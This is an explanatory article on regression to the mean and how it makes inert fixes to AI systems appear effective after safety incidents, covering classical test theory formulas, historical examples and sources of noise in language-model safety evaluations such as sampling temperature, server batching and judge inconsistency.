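# Regression to the mean and the apparent success of AI fixes made after incidents

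## Regression to the mean and why fixes follow the worst results

Regression to the mean is the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by one nearer the average. The pupils with the lowest marks on one exam mostly do a little better on the next, whether or not anybody coaches them. The failure rates of artificial intelligence systems behave in the same way. Developers usually repair these systems after an incident, meaning a harmful or alarming output, action or test result that leads them to respond. A fix is any change made in response to an incident, such as retraining, a filter, a return to an earlier version, or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message). Since the incident was unusually bad, later results would probably have been better even without a fix, but the developer may credit the fix for the improvement. Software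 engineers also use the word "regression" for a defect that a new release introduces, which is an unrelated meaning.

Suppose a team tests a chatbot every Monday with 200 fresh requests for dangerous help, and the chatbot usually complies with about eight of them. One Monday it complies with 14. The team rewrites the system prompt. The following Monday the chatbot complies with seven, half as many, and the team reports a success.

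If the chatbot's underlying failure rate is 4 per cent, a count of 14 or more turns up by chance about once in 32 weeks, so a team that tests every Monday should expect one or two such counts a year. Even if the team had left the system prompt alone, the best forecast for the following Monday would have been eight failures, the same as for any other Monday. Most of the fall was therefore to be expected with or without the new prompt, and the difference between eight and seven is far too small to show that the prompt helped. It may have helped, but a fix with no effect on the failure rate would, on average, have led to much the same report.

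### True rates, observed rates and luck

The argument depends on splitting each observed failure rate into a true rate plus an error, called luck here. The observed rate is the share of failures in one finite test or period, while the true rate is the share that endless testing under fixed conditions would show. Good and bad luck cancel out over many weeks, but not among weeks picked for their terrible results, because bad luck helped get those weeks picked. Only the true rate carries over when the team tests again.

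The greater the role of chance in a result, the more the next one tends to fall back toward the average, as the free statistics textbook OnlineStatBook explains in its chapter *Regression Toward the Mean*. If luck played no part, a second test would repeat the first. If every week had the same true rate, the best forecast after any week, however bad, would be the overall average. Most cases lie in between. Trott's *Regression to the mean* gives an example from baseball. The seven best hitters of 2014 all had lower batting averages in 2015. The leader fell from .341 to .313, which was still very good, because he was a very good hitter who had probably also been lucky in 2014.

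Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* gives an example closer to an AI developer's situation. A researcher picks the first-grade children with the worst reading scores in a school system, gives them a drug that is supposed to improve reading, and tests them again. Their average score will almost certainly rise even if the drug is useless. We can see that the drug isn't needed to explain the rise by looking backwards in time. The worst week in a stable series usually has a better week before it as well as after it, and a fix made after the worst week can't have caused the better week before it.

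Chance affects the results of AI evaluations at several points. In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks or requests and score its responses by a rule. Many safety evaluations use adversarial requests, which are written to trick the model into breaking its rules. Testers summarise the results by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts judged to have drawn out forbidden behaviour. The judge, a person or model that labels each response as safe or unsafe, may label the same borderline response differently on two occasions. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it fully the next time. Statisticians call the variation between repeated tests of an unchanged model sampling noise.

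Retraining adds another source of chance. The training seed is a number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with different true failure rates. Once a system is in public use, its failure rate also depends on the traffic mix, which is the share of each kind of request it receives. If more people than usual ask about explosives one week, failures may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

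The last term is the baseline, the measurement a developer compares with the result after the fix. The team in the example used its bad Monday as the baseline. If it had used the average of the previous 20 Mondays, it would have compared seven failures with about eight and seen very little improvement.

### Galton's heights and the flight instructors

The English scientist Francis Galton described the pattern in the 1880s, in a study of heredity. He compared the heights of grown children with the average heights of their parents, and found that very tall parents had children who were taller than most people but closer to the average than their parents were. The children of very short parents were also closer to the average. Galton estimated that children differed from the average by about two thirds as much as their parents did, so parents three inches above the average would tend to have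 children two inches above it. He called this "regression towards mediocrity" and attributed it to the influence of more distant ancestors, who were more ordinary than the parents.

Regression to the mean needs no special cause. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) that regression between two equally variable quantities is the same thing as a correlation of less than one. Explaining the regression therefore means explaining why the correlation is imperfect, and for two noisy tests of the same chatbot, the noise is a sufficient explanation.

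Kahneman and Tversky's best-known illustration came from the experience of one of them. The instructors at a flight school had taken psychologists' advice and praised every well-executed manoeuvre. After a while they objected that praise for a complex manoeuvre typically made the next attempt worse. A later version, from a 1974 passage reprinted by Decision Science News, adds that the instructors also admonished trainees after poor landings, saw better landings follow, and concluded that punishment works and reward does not. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a pilot's performance is not perfectly reliable and that real progress from one attempt to the next is slow. An exceptionally good attempt is therefore likely to be followed by a worse one, and a bad attempt by a better one, whatever the instructor does.

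Kahneman later recalled improvising a demonstration for the instructors. Each of them threw two coins at a target behind his back, with no feedback. Most of those who had done best on the first throw did worse on the second, and most of those who had done worst improved, although nobody had praised or scolded anyone.

Training in statistics does not seem to help people much in recognising regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky gave the flight-school problem to psychology graduate students who had almost certainly studied regression, and none of them named it as a possible cause. They suggested instead that praise had made the pilots overconfident, or that the instructors' impressions were biased. In another problem, the students read that a randomly selected person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that the score was the sum of a "true" score and a random error. They were asked to give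 a range for the true score. Since 140 is far above the average, the error was more likely to have raised the score than lowered it, so the range should extend further below 140 than above it. Of 108 students, 73 centred the range on 140, 24 correctly shifted it down, and 11 shifted it up. A team that measures a 7 per cent failure rate on one bad Monday and assumes this is its system's underlying rate makes the same mistake as the 73 students.

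### What sets off a fix

Like the flight instructors, AI developers respond to what they have just seen. A developer may decide, for example, to step in whenever the weekly attack success rate reaches 6 per cent, or 12 failures in 200 attempts. If the true rate is constant at 4 per cent, an unchanged chatbot will reach that threshold about one week in nine. The count averages 13 failures in those weeks and eight in the weeks that follow. A developer that responds each time with a fix that has no effect will therefore see failures drop by almost 40 per cent on average, and will see some improvement about 93 times in a hundred.

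An alarm on a dashboard selects for bad luck even more strongly, because a dashboard usually tracks many categories at once, such as self-harm, weapons, fraud and privacy, perhaps separately by language. Suppose there are 20 categories, each with 200 independent tests a week and a true failure rate of 4 per cent, and the alarm goes off when any category reaches 14 failures. A given category will rarely reach 14, but at least one of the 20 will do so in nearly half of all weeks. The team then works on the category that raised the alarm, which is the one that has just had the worst luck.

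Complaints that spread among users come from a small, selected part of a much larger pool of conversations. Millions of people may put similar questions to a chatbot, and the one who gets a shocking answer posts a screenshot. Suppose the request in the screenshot produces the shocking answer one time in 50. An engineer who ships a fix that does nothing and then tries the request once will get a harmless answer 49 times out of 50, and may well close the ticket. The screenshot was genuine and the problem remains, but it was always less frequent than a single screenshot made it look.

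Press reports add another round of selection, because journalists choose the most striking cases from those that users and researchers have already singled out. Publicity can also change who uses the system and what they ask of it, which shifts the failure rate for reasons other than selection. A release on a date fixed months in advance involves no selection of this kind, because recent results don't affect its timing.

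Developers are right to respond to the worst results, because those are the most likely to reflect a real fault, and ignoring them would be negligent. The error is using the result that prompted a fix as the baseline for judging that fix.

### How people and organisations learn the wrong lesson

In *Specious Learning About Reward and Punishment* (1985), the psychologist Paul Schaffner tested whether people would notice, given enough repetitions, that their responses made no difference. Thomas Gilovich recounts the experiment in *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991). Participants played a teacher who wanted a pupil to arrive at school by 8:30. A computer displayed the pupil's arrival time on 15 successive days, always between 8:20 and 8:40, and after each arrival the participant could praise the pupil, reprimand him or say nothing. The computer had fixed the times in advance, so no response could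 affect them. Participants mostly praised early arrivals and reprimanded late ones, and 70 per cent concluded that reprimands worked better than praise.

If every time in the range was equally likely, late arrivals averaged 8:35 and the day after a late arrival averaged 8:30, so each reprimand appeared to make the next arrival five minutes earlier. Praise appeared to make it five minutes later. Participants could have said nothing after a late arrival and seen what followed, but people who reprimand nearly every late arrival collect almost no such cases. Similarly, a developer that fixes something after every incident has no cases that show what follows an incident without a fix.

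Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001), in *Punishment Without Cause*, ran a field experiment in which subordinates' performance was entirely random, and found only partial support for the idea that leaders learn to prefer punishment. Leaders who thought their subordinates able punished them more over time and rewarded them about as much as before. Leaders who thought little of their subordinates cut rewards and left punishments unchanged, though this second pattern was not statistically significant. The leaders' prior beliefs thus affected what they learned. Hogarth and Soyer (2021), in *Regression to the Mean*, noted a lack of systematic experiments on whether people recognise regression at all. The 70 per cent in Schaffner's experiment cannot be assumed to hold for engineers, who keep logs and can rerun a test, but the experiment does show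 how readily people make the mistake when they have only the sequence of events to go on.

Organisations can also feel strongly that they have learned something when they have misjudged which actions led to which outcomes. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) calls this superstitious learning. Argyris and Schon, two theorists of organisational learning, described it as the belief that when one event follows another, the first must have caused the second.

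Levitt and March traced much of this to situations in which whether a result is judged a success hardly depends on what the organisation does. In very good times nearly any routine seems to work, so the organisation becomes attached to whatever it tried early on. The weeks after an incident are similar, since nearly any fix will seem to work. If a team edited the system prompt after its first alarm and the next week was better, it will probably edit the prompt again after the next alarm, and the following week will probably be better again. When targets are so high that no routine can meet them, the organisation instead keeps switching routines in search of one that works. A developer might do the same if it treated every failure as proof that the last fix had not held.

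Targets that closely follow recent performance cause a subtler problem. They always lie near the current level, so, as Levitt and March observed, whether performance lands above or below them is almost a matter of chance. For example, an alarm that goes off whenever this week's failures exceed last month's average will go off in nearly half of all weeks, even if the system hasn't changed. People tend to respond to each alarm with a fix, and about as many of those fixes will seem to work as would be expected by chance.

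Frequent fixes also destroy the evidence that could expose the mistake. Levitt and March argued that an organisation which makes many small changes alters its situation before it can understand it, and so tends to drift at random instead of improving. They recommended patience, which is sound advice for a manufacturer tuning a production line but harder to follow for a developer whose chatbot has just told someone how to hurt themselves. Internal politics also makes learning harder, because leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on others, and a policy's advocates tend to read its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it hard enough. Levitt and March were reviewing research on organisations in general, and their account of superstitious learning rests more on theoretical argument than on measurement. But the conditions they described (few observations, frequent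 changes and moving targets) are easy to recognise in a team that ships a fix every week.

### Luck, trends and real effects

A better week after a fix can come from luck or from other causes, and each leaves a different pattern in the record. If regression to the mean is the only cause, the true rate never changes. The weeks before the incident look ordinary, the incident appears as a spike, and the weeks afterwards vary around the old average as widely as before.

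A lasting trend is a change in the true rate that began before the fix and would have continued without it. If failures had been falling by a few each month because users were giving up on an old trick, they would keep falling after the fix, and a before-and-after comparison would make the fix look responsible for the decline. Trends can also hide a fix that works. If attackers are getting better and the true rate is climbing from 4 to 5 to 6 per cent, a fix that holds it at 6 looks useless, although it may have prevented a rise to 7.

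A fix has a real effect if it changes the true failure rate in a way that would not have happened otherwise. For the chatbot that usually has eight failures, a run of later Mondays averaging clearly fewer than eight would be evidence of such an effect. A single Monday below 14 is almost no evidence, because it would be likely even without the fix.

Sometimes, though, an incident reflects a change in the true failure rate, and the recovery is more than luck. Suppose a faulty update raises the chatbot's failures from eight in 200 to 40. Chance would almost never produce 40 failures at a true rate of 4 per cent, and there is no reason to expect the count to fall back while the update stays in place. If the developer withdraws the update and failures return to eight, the withdrawal very probably caused the recovery, even though failures also return to normal after a spike of bad luck.

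A fix may remove a real fault in the same week that a run of bad luck ends, and the observed fall in failures is then the sum of the two effects. Regression to the mean can also hide harm. Trott points out that after a policy aimed at the counties with the lowest voter turnout, turnout may rise, but by less than it would have without the policy. The same can happen to the developer with the 6 per cent threshold. Suppose that its fix makes the chatbot worse, raising the true failure rate from 4 to 5 per cent. The weeks that set off the alarm averaged 13 failures and the weeks after the fix average ten, so the developer records an improvement of nearly a quarter.

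## How much improvement a fix that does nothing will show

If a developer responds to an unusually bad result with an inert fix, meaning one that has no effect on the failure rate, we can calculate in advance how much improvement to expect on average. We need to know the bad result, the average of the results it stood out from, and the share of the variation among those results that reflects real differences.

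### True rate plus noise

Consider a group of similar units, such as the harm categories in one round of safety tests, or the successive weeks in which a team tests one chatbot. Each unit has a true rate T and an observed rate X, and the noise E is the difference between them:

X = T + E

Psychologists use the same equation for exam scores, in what they call classical test theory. The noise averages zero over repeated tests, and units with high true rates are no more prone to bad luck than units with low ones. We can measure variation by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). The variance of the observed rates is then the variance of the true rates plus the variance of the noise. Reliability, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the share of the total that comes from the true rates:

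ρ = variance of true rates ÷ variance of observed rates

A team can't observe the true rates, but it can estimate ρ without them. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) lists several equivalent definitions of reliability, including the correlation between two equally noisy tests of the same units. A team could calculate that correlation by testing all its categories twice, changing nothing in between.

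Now take a unit with an observed rate x, in a group whose average is μ (mu). Part of the gap between x and μ is real and part is luck. If the average true rate rises in a straight line with the observed rate, the slope of the line is the covariance of T and X divided by the variance of X. Since the noise is unrelated to T, that covariance is simply the variance of T, and the slope is ρ. On average, then, a share ρ of the gap is real, and the best estimate of the unit's true rate is

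μ + ρ(x − μ)

A retest brings fresh noise, which averages zero, so this is also the best forecast of the next observed rate. The fall to expect after an inert fix is the rest of the gap:

(1 − ρ)(x − μ)

Brennan writes the forecast as (1 − ρ)μ + ρx, a form he credits to Kelley. It is a weighted average of the group's mean, μ, and the unit's own result, x, where ρ is the test's reliability. The less reliable the test, the more weight the group's mean gets. If ρ is 0, every unit has the same forecast. The chatbot tested every Monday is an example, since its true rate was the same every week. If ρ is 1, there is no noise, so the forecast equals the last result and a fix that does nothing shows no improvement.

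### Forty harm categories

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 40 categories of harm, with 50 prompts in each. The true failure rates average 4 per cent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so nearly all of them lie between 2 and 6 per cent. In one category the chatbot fails on six of the 50 prompts, an observed rate of 12 per cent. The developer applies a fix that does nothing and tests again with 50 new prompts.

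For a single prompt with a 4 per cent chance of failure, the variance is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. Averaging over 50 prompts divides this by 50, giving a noise variance of about 0.00077 and a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The variance of the true rates is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. Reliability is therefore 0.0001 ÷ 0.00087, or about 0.12, so nearly nine tenths of the variance between the categories is noise.

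The forecast for the bad category is its group's average of 4 per cent plus about 0.12 of the eight-point gap, or 4.9 per cent. The developer should expect a fall of 59 per cent even with no repair. About seven of the eight points by which the category exceeded the average were luck.

If the true rates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, at least one of the 40 categories will reach 12 per cent in more than half of all rounds. A retest of that category will show fewer than six failures about 96 per cent of the time. More often than not it will show two or fewer, and the developer could report that it had cut failures by two thirds. But the forecast is an average, and a single category can get worse. Morton and Torgerson (2003) make the same point about hospitals in *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care*. A manager who takes over one of the worst hospitals will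 probably see it improve, but some hospitals will get worse.

The opposite happens to the categories with the best results. In a typical round the chatbot passes every prompt in about six of the 40 categories. The forecast failure rate for those categories is 3.5 per cent, so they will seem to have got worse. The average over all 40 stays at 4 per cent, and the results are as widely spread as before, with different categories at the extremes.

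More prompts reduce the noise. With 500 per category, reliability rises to about 0.57. An observed rate of 12 per cent would be almost impossible by luck, but 7 per cent is about as unusual as 12 per cent was with fewer prompts. A category observed at 7 per cent is forecast to fall to 5.7 per cent, a drop of 19 per cent. The table shows how the number of prompts affects the forecast for a category with an observed rate of 8 per cent.

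| Prompts per category | Standard deviation of the noise | Reliability (ρ) | Forecast for the retest | Fall after an inert fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 4.5% | 44% |
| 200 | 1.4 points | 0.34 | 5.4% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.9 points | 0.57 | 6.3% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 points | 0.84 | 7.4% | 8% |

A test's reliability also depends on how much the true failure rates vary between categories. If the true rates had a standard deviation of three points instead of one, the same 50 prompts would give a reliability of about 0.55, and the forecast for a category at 12 per cent would be 8.4 per cent. A test can therefore distinguish very safe categories from very unsafe ones and still be nearly useless for ranking 40 categories that all fail about equally often.

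The extra prompts have to go into the first test. If the developer measures the bad category with 50 prompts and then tests the supposedly repaired chatbot with 5,000, the second result will be a precise measurement of something near 4.9 per cent, but the 12 per cent from the first test will still be just as inflated.

### Every category above a threshold

Developers often work on everything that crosses a line, and then quote the average improvement. If the observed rates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average fall after an inert fix, for all units above a threshold c, is

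(1 − ρ) · σ · φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − μ) ÷ σ

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the observed rates in the whole group, including the noise, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the threshold. The height of the standard bell curve at z is φ(z), and the proportion of the curve below z is Φ(z), so 1 − Φ(z) is the proportion above. Dividing φ(z) by 1 − Φ(z) gives the average distance from the mean, in standard deviations, of the units beyond the threshold. The formula is therefore the earlier one, with the average gap of the selected units in place of the gap of a single unit.

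With 50 prompts in each of the 40 categories, σ is about 2.9 points. If the developer works on every category that reaches 8 per cent, z is 1.36 and the ratio is 1.82, so the selected categories average about 9.4 per cent before the fix. Their forecast is 4.6 per cent, so the developer can expect failures to halve even if the fix does nothing.

*How Much of the Placebo 'Effect' Is Really Statistical Regression?* (Senn, 1988) corrects an easy mistake. Three medical researchers had calculated the change for patients above a cutoff by multiplying 1 − ρ by the distance from the mean to the cutoff. That gives the change for a patient exactly at the cutoff, but most of the selected patients are further from the mean. In the example, this mistake would give a fall of 3.5 points instead of the correct 4.7.

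A stricter threshold produces a larger false improvement. Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, takes a measure with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a before-and-after correlation of 0.6. Without treatment, the expected fall is 6.1 points for people who score above 60 and 7.8 for people who score above 65. If researchers expected a total fall of eight points in the second group, the treatment would account for only about a quarter of a point. Linden calculated that a study would need 8,661 participants to detect so small an effect reliably, while a calculation that ignored regression to the mean would give nine.

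The formula works well on data that fit its assumptions. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) simulated medical costs for 10,000 people with no treatment and followed the most expensive fifth from one period to the next. When the correlation between periods was 0.25, their average cost fell by $1,417, and the formula matched this to within a dollar. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.75, the fall was $945 and $472, in proportion to 1 − ρ. The paper also reports real costs for chronically ill members of a health plan over two years in which the plan ran no programme for their conditions. In each of three disease groups, the costliest fifth averaged between $20,000 and $27,000 in the first year and between $7,000 and $10,000 in the second.

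Failure counts are whole numbers out of a fixed number of prompts, so the bell curve only approximates them. Khan and Olivier (2019), in *Regression to the mean for the bivariate binomial distribution*, derived formulas for counts of this kind. *Quantifying and Estimating Regression to the Mean Effect for Bivariate Beta-Binomial Distribution* (2024) extends the work to a distribution that lets the true rate differ between units, as it does between the 40 categories. For those categories, the bell curve gives an average fall of 4.7 points, close to the 4.6 from an exact calculation using the possible counts.

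### When the formula applies

Both formulas require that the developer picked the unit because of the measurement that now serves as its baseline, and that this measurement is noisy. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean: what it is and how to deal with it*, similarly found that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a subgroup selected by its baseline value.

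The first condition has an exact counterpart in test theory. Brennan notes that the errors in any group of examinees average zero, provided that nobody selected the examinees by their observed scores. Selecting them that way makes the errors depend on the true scores. Among categories with an observed rate of exactly 12 per cent, for example, one with a true rate of 5 per cent must have had seven points of bad luck, and one with a true rate of 3 per cent must have had nine. A category's true rate therefore completely determines its luck within this group, although the two are unrelated across the full set of 40.

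If the developer chooses a category for a reason unrelated to its test result, such as alphabetical order or a new law that covers it, chance is as likely to have raised the baseline as lowered it. A fix that does nothing would then show no change on average, however noisy the test. The same holds if a user's complaint prompts the fix and the baseline is a routine test from the month before, unless whatever caused the complaint also raised that month's result.

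The second condition fails if repeated tests always agree. A filter that blocks a fixed list of words will treat the same 50 prompts identically every time, so luck plays no part in the result if the developer cares only about those prompts. But if the prompts stand for the many others that users might write, the result depends partly on which 50 the developer happened to pick, and a new set would show regression to the mean.

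### Which mean a category returns to

A category returns to its own true rate, and the forecast uses the group average only because nobody knows that rate. The figure of 4.9 per cent is an estimate of the rate the bad category has had all along. The fall happens once, after the result that the developer selected. If the developer kept testing without changing anything, later results would scatter around the category's true rate and would not keep falling from 4.9 toward 4 per cent.

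The estimate depends on what the developer knows about the category. Healy and Goldstein (1978) illustrate this in *Regression to the mean* with an example about height. If a father is 180 centimetres tall in a population that averages 160, and the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is 0.5, we should expect his son to be 170 centimetres tall. If we then learn that the father belongs to a social class that averages 166 centimetres, he is less exceptional than he seemed, and we should expect his son to be 173 centimetres tall.

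Suppose also that eight of the 40 categories concern weapons, and that their true rates average 5.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the category at 12 per cent is one of these eight, its forecast rises from 4.9 to about 5.8 per cent. The other 32 categories must then average about 3.6 per cent, and if the category at 12 per cent is one of them, its forecast falls to 4.2 per cent.

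Brennan points out that an examinee has, in theory, one of these estimates for each subgroup they belong to. Pulling all 40 categories toward one average keeps their ranking the same, but pulling each toward the average of its own subgroup can change it. A weapons category at 10 per cent then has a worse forecast (5.7 per cent) than an unrelated category at 12 per cent. A developer could pick whichever group makes its fix look best, so it should choose the group before it sees the retest. Anyone who later uses the formula to correct a published result should take the same care.

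### Skewed failure rates

The forecast so far has risen in a straight line with the observed rate, which is a good description if the true rates form a single hump around their average. But failure rates may well be skewed, with many categories close together and a few far worse.

If 39 categories have a true rate of about 3.8 per cent and the last has a true rate of about 10.3 per cent, the average is still 4 per cent and the standard deviation is still one point. Reliability with 50 prompts is also still 0.12, so the formula gives the same forecasts as before, but they are now wrong for the worst results. A category with six failures has about a 31 per cent chance of being the one with the high rate, and its forecast should be 5.8 per cent instead of 4.9. With eight failures, an observed rate of 16 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent and the forecast should be 8.9 per cent. The formula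 would give 5.4 per cent, and a developer that relied on it would dismiss a real fault as mostly luck. The faulty update that raised a chatbot's failures from eight to 40 in 200 is an extreme case of the same kind.

With 500 prompts per category, a result can be likely to move away from the average. A category at 8 per cent is then almost certainly the bad category with a result that is low by chance, and its forecast is about 10.1 per cent. Healy and Goldstein warned that no general statement is possible when the relationship is not a straight line. But Samuels (1991), in *Statistical Reversion toward the Mean*, showed that the average of the upper part of a distribution moves back toward the mean much more universally than individual values do. The developer that works on every category above 6 per cent will therefore still see a false improvement on average, even if one of them is likely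 to get worse.

Tweedie's formula covers both patterns, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a paper on genetics, sets it out for noise that follows a bell curve. Written for failure rates, the formula puts the expected true rate at

x + (variance of the noise) × (slope of log p at x)

where p is the curve that describes how common each observed rate is. Usually, extreme results become rarer the further out we go, so the slope is negative and the forecast lies below x. If p is itself a bell curve, the correction works out to exactly (1 − ρ)(x − μ). Just short of a second cluster of bad categories, results become more common as x rises. The slope is then positive and the forecast lies above x, as it did for the category at 8 per cent. The formula needs no knowledge of the true rates, but it does need a good picture of the observed ones, and 40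 results give only a rough picture of the tail, where the incidents are.

Skewness can also make the usual formula understate regression to the mean. Linden (2013) applied the formula to physical health scores from the untreated control group of a coaching study. The scores had a long lower tail. For people below the cutoff, the formula predicted a rise of 3.4 points, and the actual rise was 8.3. The sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the two figures ran from 1.1 to 8.7 points. The formula should overstate regression to the mean if the long tail comes from a few units that really are much worse than the rest. It should understate it if the tail comes from noise that occasionally produces extreme results, perhaps because a judge mislabels a whole batch of responses.

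### Luck that lasts from one period to the next

The simplest model has a fixed true rate and errors that are independent between tests. Johnson and George (1991), in *Effect of regression to the mean in the presence of within‐subject variability*, added within-subject effects that are correlated over time. Models of systems in public use probably need these effects too, because a trick for getting around a chatbot's rules may circulate for several weeks before people tire of it.

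In a hypothetical case, lasting differences account for a fifth of the variance between categories, temporary conditions of this sort for half, and fresh weekly noise for the remaining three tenths. The temporary conditions have a correlation of 0.8 from each week to the next. A category ten points above the average one week is then expected to be six points above it the next week, 3.6 points above it after five weeks, and about 2.5 after ten. If the developer applied a fix that does nothing in the first week, failures would drop at once and then keep declining for two months. An engineer could easily mistake this for a good fix gradually taking effect.

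Lasting luck also weakens two common precautions. One is to average several measurements before the fix, which works well if their errors are independent. Senn objected that this was optimistic, because measurements taken close together before a treatment are not a random sample of the whole period up to the final assessment. For example, one popular trick may cause four bad weeks in a row, and averaging those weeks would not remove its effect.

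The other precaution is to use one measurement to choose the unit and a second, fresh one as the baseline. Senn showed that this removes the effect only if the first measurement is equally correlated with the baseline and the final result. Usually it is more strongly correlated with the baseline, which is taken sooner. In the example, a baseline taken one week after the incident would still be six points above the average, and a final test four weeks later would be 3.6 points above it. The developer would see a false improvement of 2.4 points, much less than the 6.4 points it would see using the incident itself as the baseline.

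The true rates may also spread further apart between the two tests. Linden's 2026 paper gives a version of the threshold formula for this, in which σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations before and after, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of results:

(σ₁ − ρσ₂) · φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z))

In the example with a threshold of 65, the expected fall was 7.8 points when both standard deviations were 10. If the retest's standard deviation is 15 instead, the fall shrinks to 1.9 points. If it is 20 and the correlation rises to 0.9, the selected people should move 15.5 points further from the average. This reversal requires the real differences between people to grow. Extra noise in the retest can't cause it, because noise lowers the correlation by the same factor as it raises the standard deviation. A reversal could happen with a chatbot if publicity about an incident led attackers to concentrate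 on its weakest categories. An ineffective fix would then be followed by more failures in those categories, and a fix that partly worked might appear to have done nothing.

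## Why an unchanged model scores differently when tested again

The calculations so far treated each prompt as a coin toss with a fixed chance of failure. In a real safety test, the score varies with the model's random choice of words, the server's workload, the judge's mistakes and the choice of prompts.

### Random words and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours high scores. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power of one over the temperature.

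Suppose the first word of a model's reply to a dangerous request determines whether it refuses or answers, and at a temperature of 1 a word that begins a refusal is 19 times as likely as one that begins an answer. The model then answers one time in 20. At a temperature of 0.5, it answers one time in 362. At zero, the software always picks the word with the highest score, so the model should refuse every time.

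A tester can make the random draws behind a model's answers repeatable by fixing the random seed. But Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this works only on exactly the same model. Once a developer changes the model, the same seed gives a new set of random draws.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often chance changes the label given to a model's answer. Four models answered 876 harmful prompts in 20 configurations, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts received more than one label. At temperature zero alone, where the seed should make no difference, 5 to 12 per cent received more than one.

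These figures overstate how often two tests disagree, because a prompt counts as unstable if even one of its answers gets a different label. Larsen also compared single answers from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority label of all 20 answers, and they matched 92.5 per cent of the time. When the temperature was held constant, a single answer matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

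Part of the instability comes from responses switching between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average share of unstable prompts fell from 24.9 per cent to 17.8 per cent if partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4 per cent if it counted as safe. Instability also varies by subject. Llama 3.1 8B's responses were substantially unstable on 89 per cent of the 112 copyright prompts and on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A false improvement is therefore more likely after a copyright incident than after one involving self-harm, at least for this model.

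Larsen's four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen left open whether larger ones behave the same way. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) later tested 19 models, most of them large, in *RefusalBench*. They gave each model 15 clearly dangerous biology prompts, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times, although for the four Claude models among them the refusals came from a content filter around the model. Qwen3 Next 80B refused 36 times. Since 36 is not a multiple of five, it must have refused at least one prompt on some tries and answered it on others, but the total doesn't show how many prompts had mixed results.

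*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate software tools, gives clearer evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3 per cent of the cases on a single run and 11 per cent at least once in ten runs. GPT-4o, a much weaker model, failed 23 and 51 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's ten-run figure would have been 3 per cent if it had behaved identically on every run, and 26 per cent if every case had carried the same 3 per cent risk. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain cases, but they still vary between runs.

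### Batching on the server

Rounding explains some of the label changes that occur at temperature zero, where the model doesn't draw tokens at random. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, can change the order of addition. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then changes too.

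Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered one question 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies shared the same first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and eight with another. When the engineers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

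Fixing the seed does not prevent an unchanged model from scoring differently because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random draws and not the arithmetic. Software that stops batching from affecting the results is slower. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why providers mostly keep such software for debugging and verification.

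A model's reply can change without changing the verdict. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, resampled 370 harmful prompts five times at temperature zero and found no new unsafe answers. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three very small models at different batch sizes, and automated scoring found changes in about 0.5 per cent of safety results. Kadadekar then read 63 of these apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer had misread. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16 per cent. Larsen's 5 to 12 per cent is much higher partly because it covers five answers, three labels and the judge's inconsistency.

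Kadadekar's last experiment is a small real example of regression to the mean. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had already changed label, using both the standard software and the batch-proof software. Only 22 changed label again with the standard software, and none did with the batch-proof software. The batch-proof software therefore reduced the number of changes from 22 to none, but without the standard rerun it would have seemed to fix all 55, including the 33 that stopped changing without any fix.

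### The judge's errors

In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 gave five answers at temperature zero that were identical, character for character, on 154 prompts, but the judge still labeled the identical answers differently on nine of them. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so on only one of 643 prompts.

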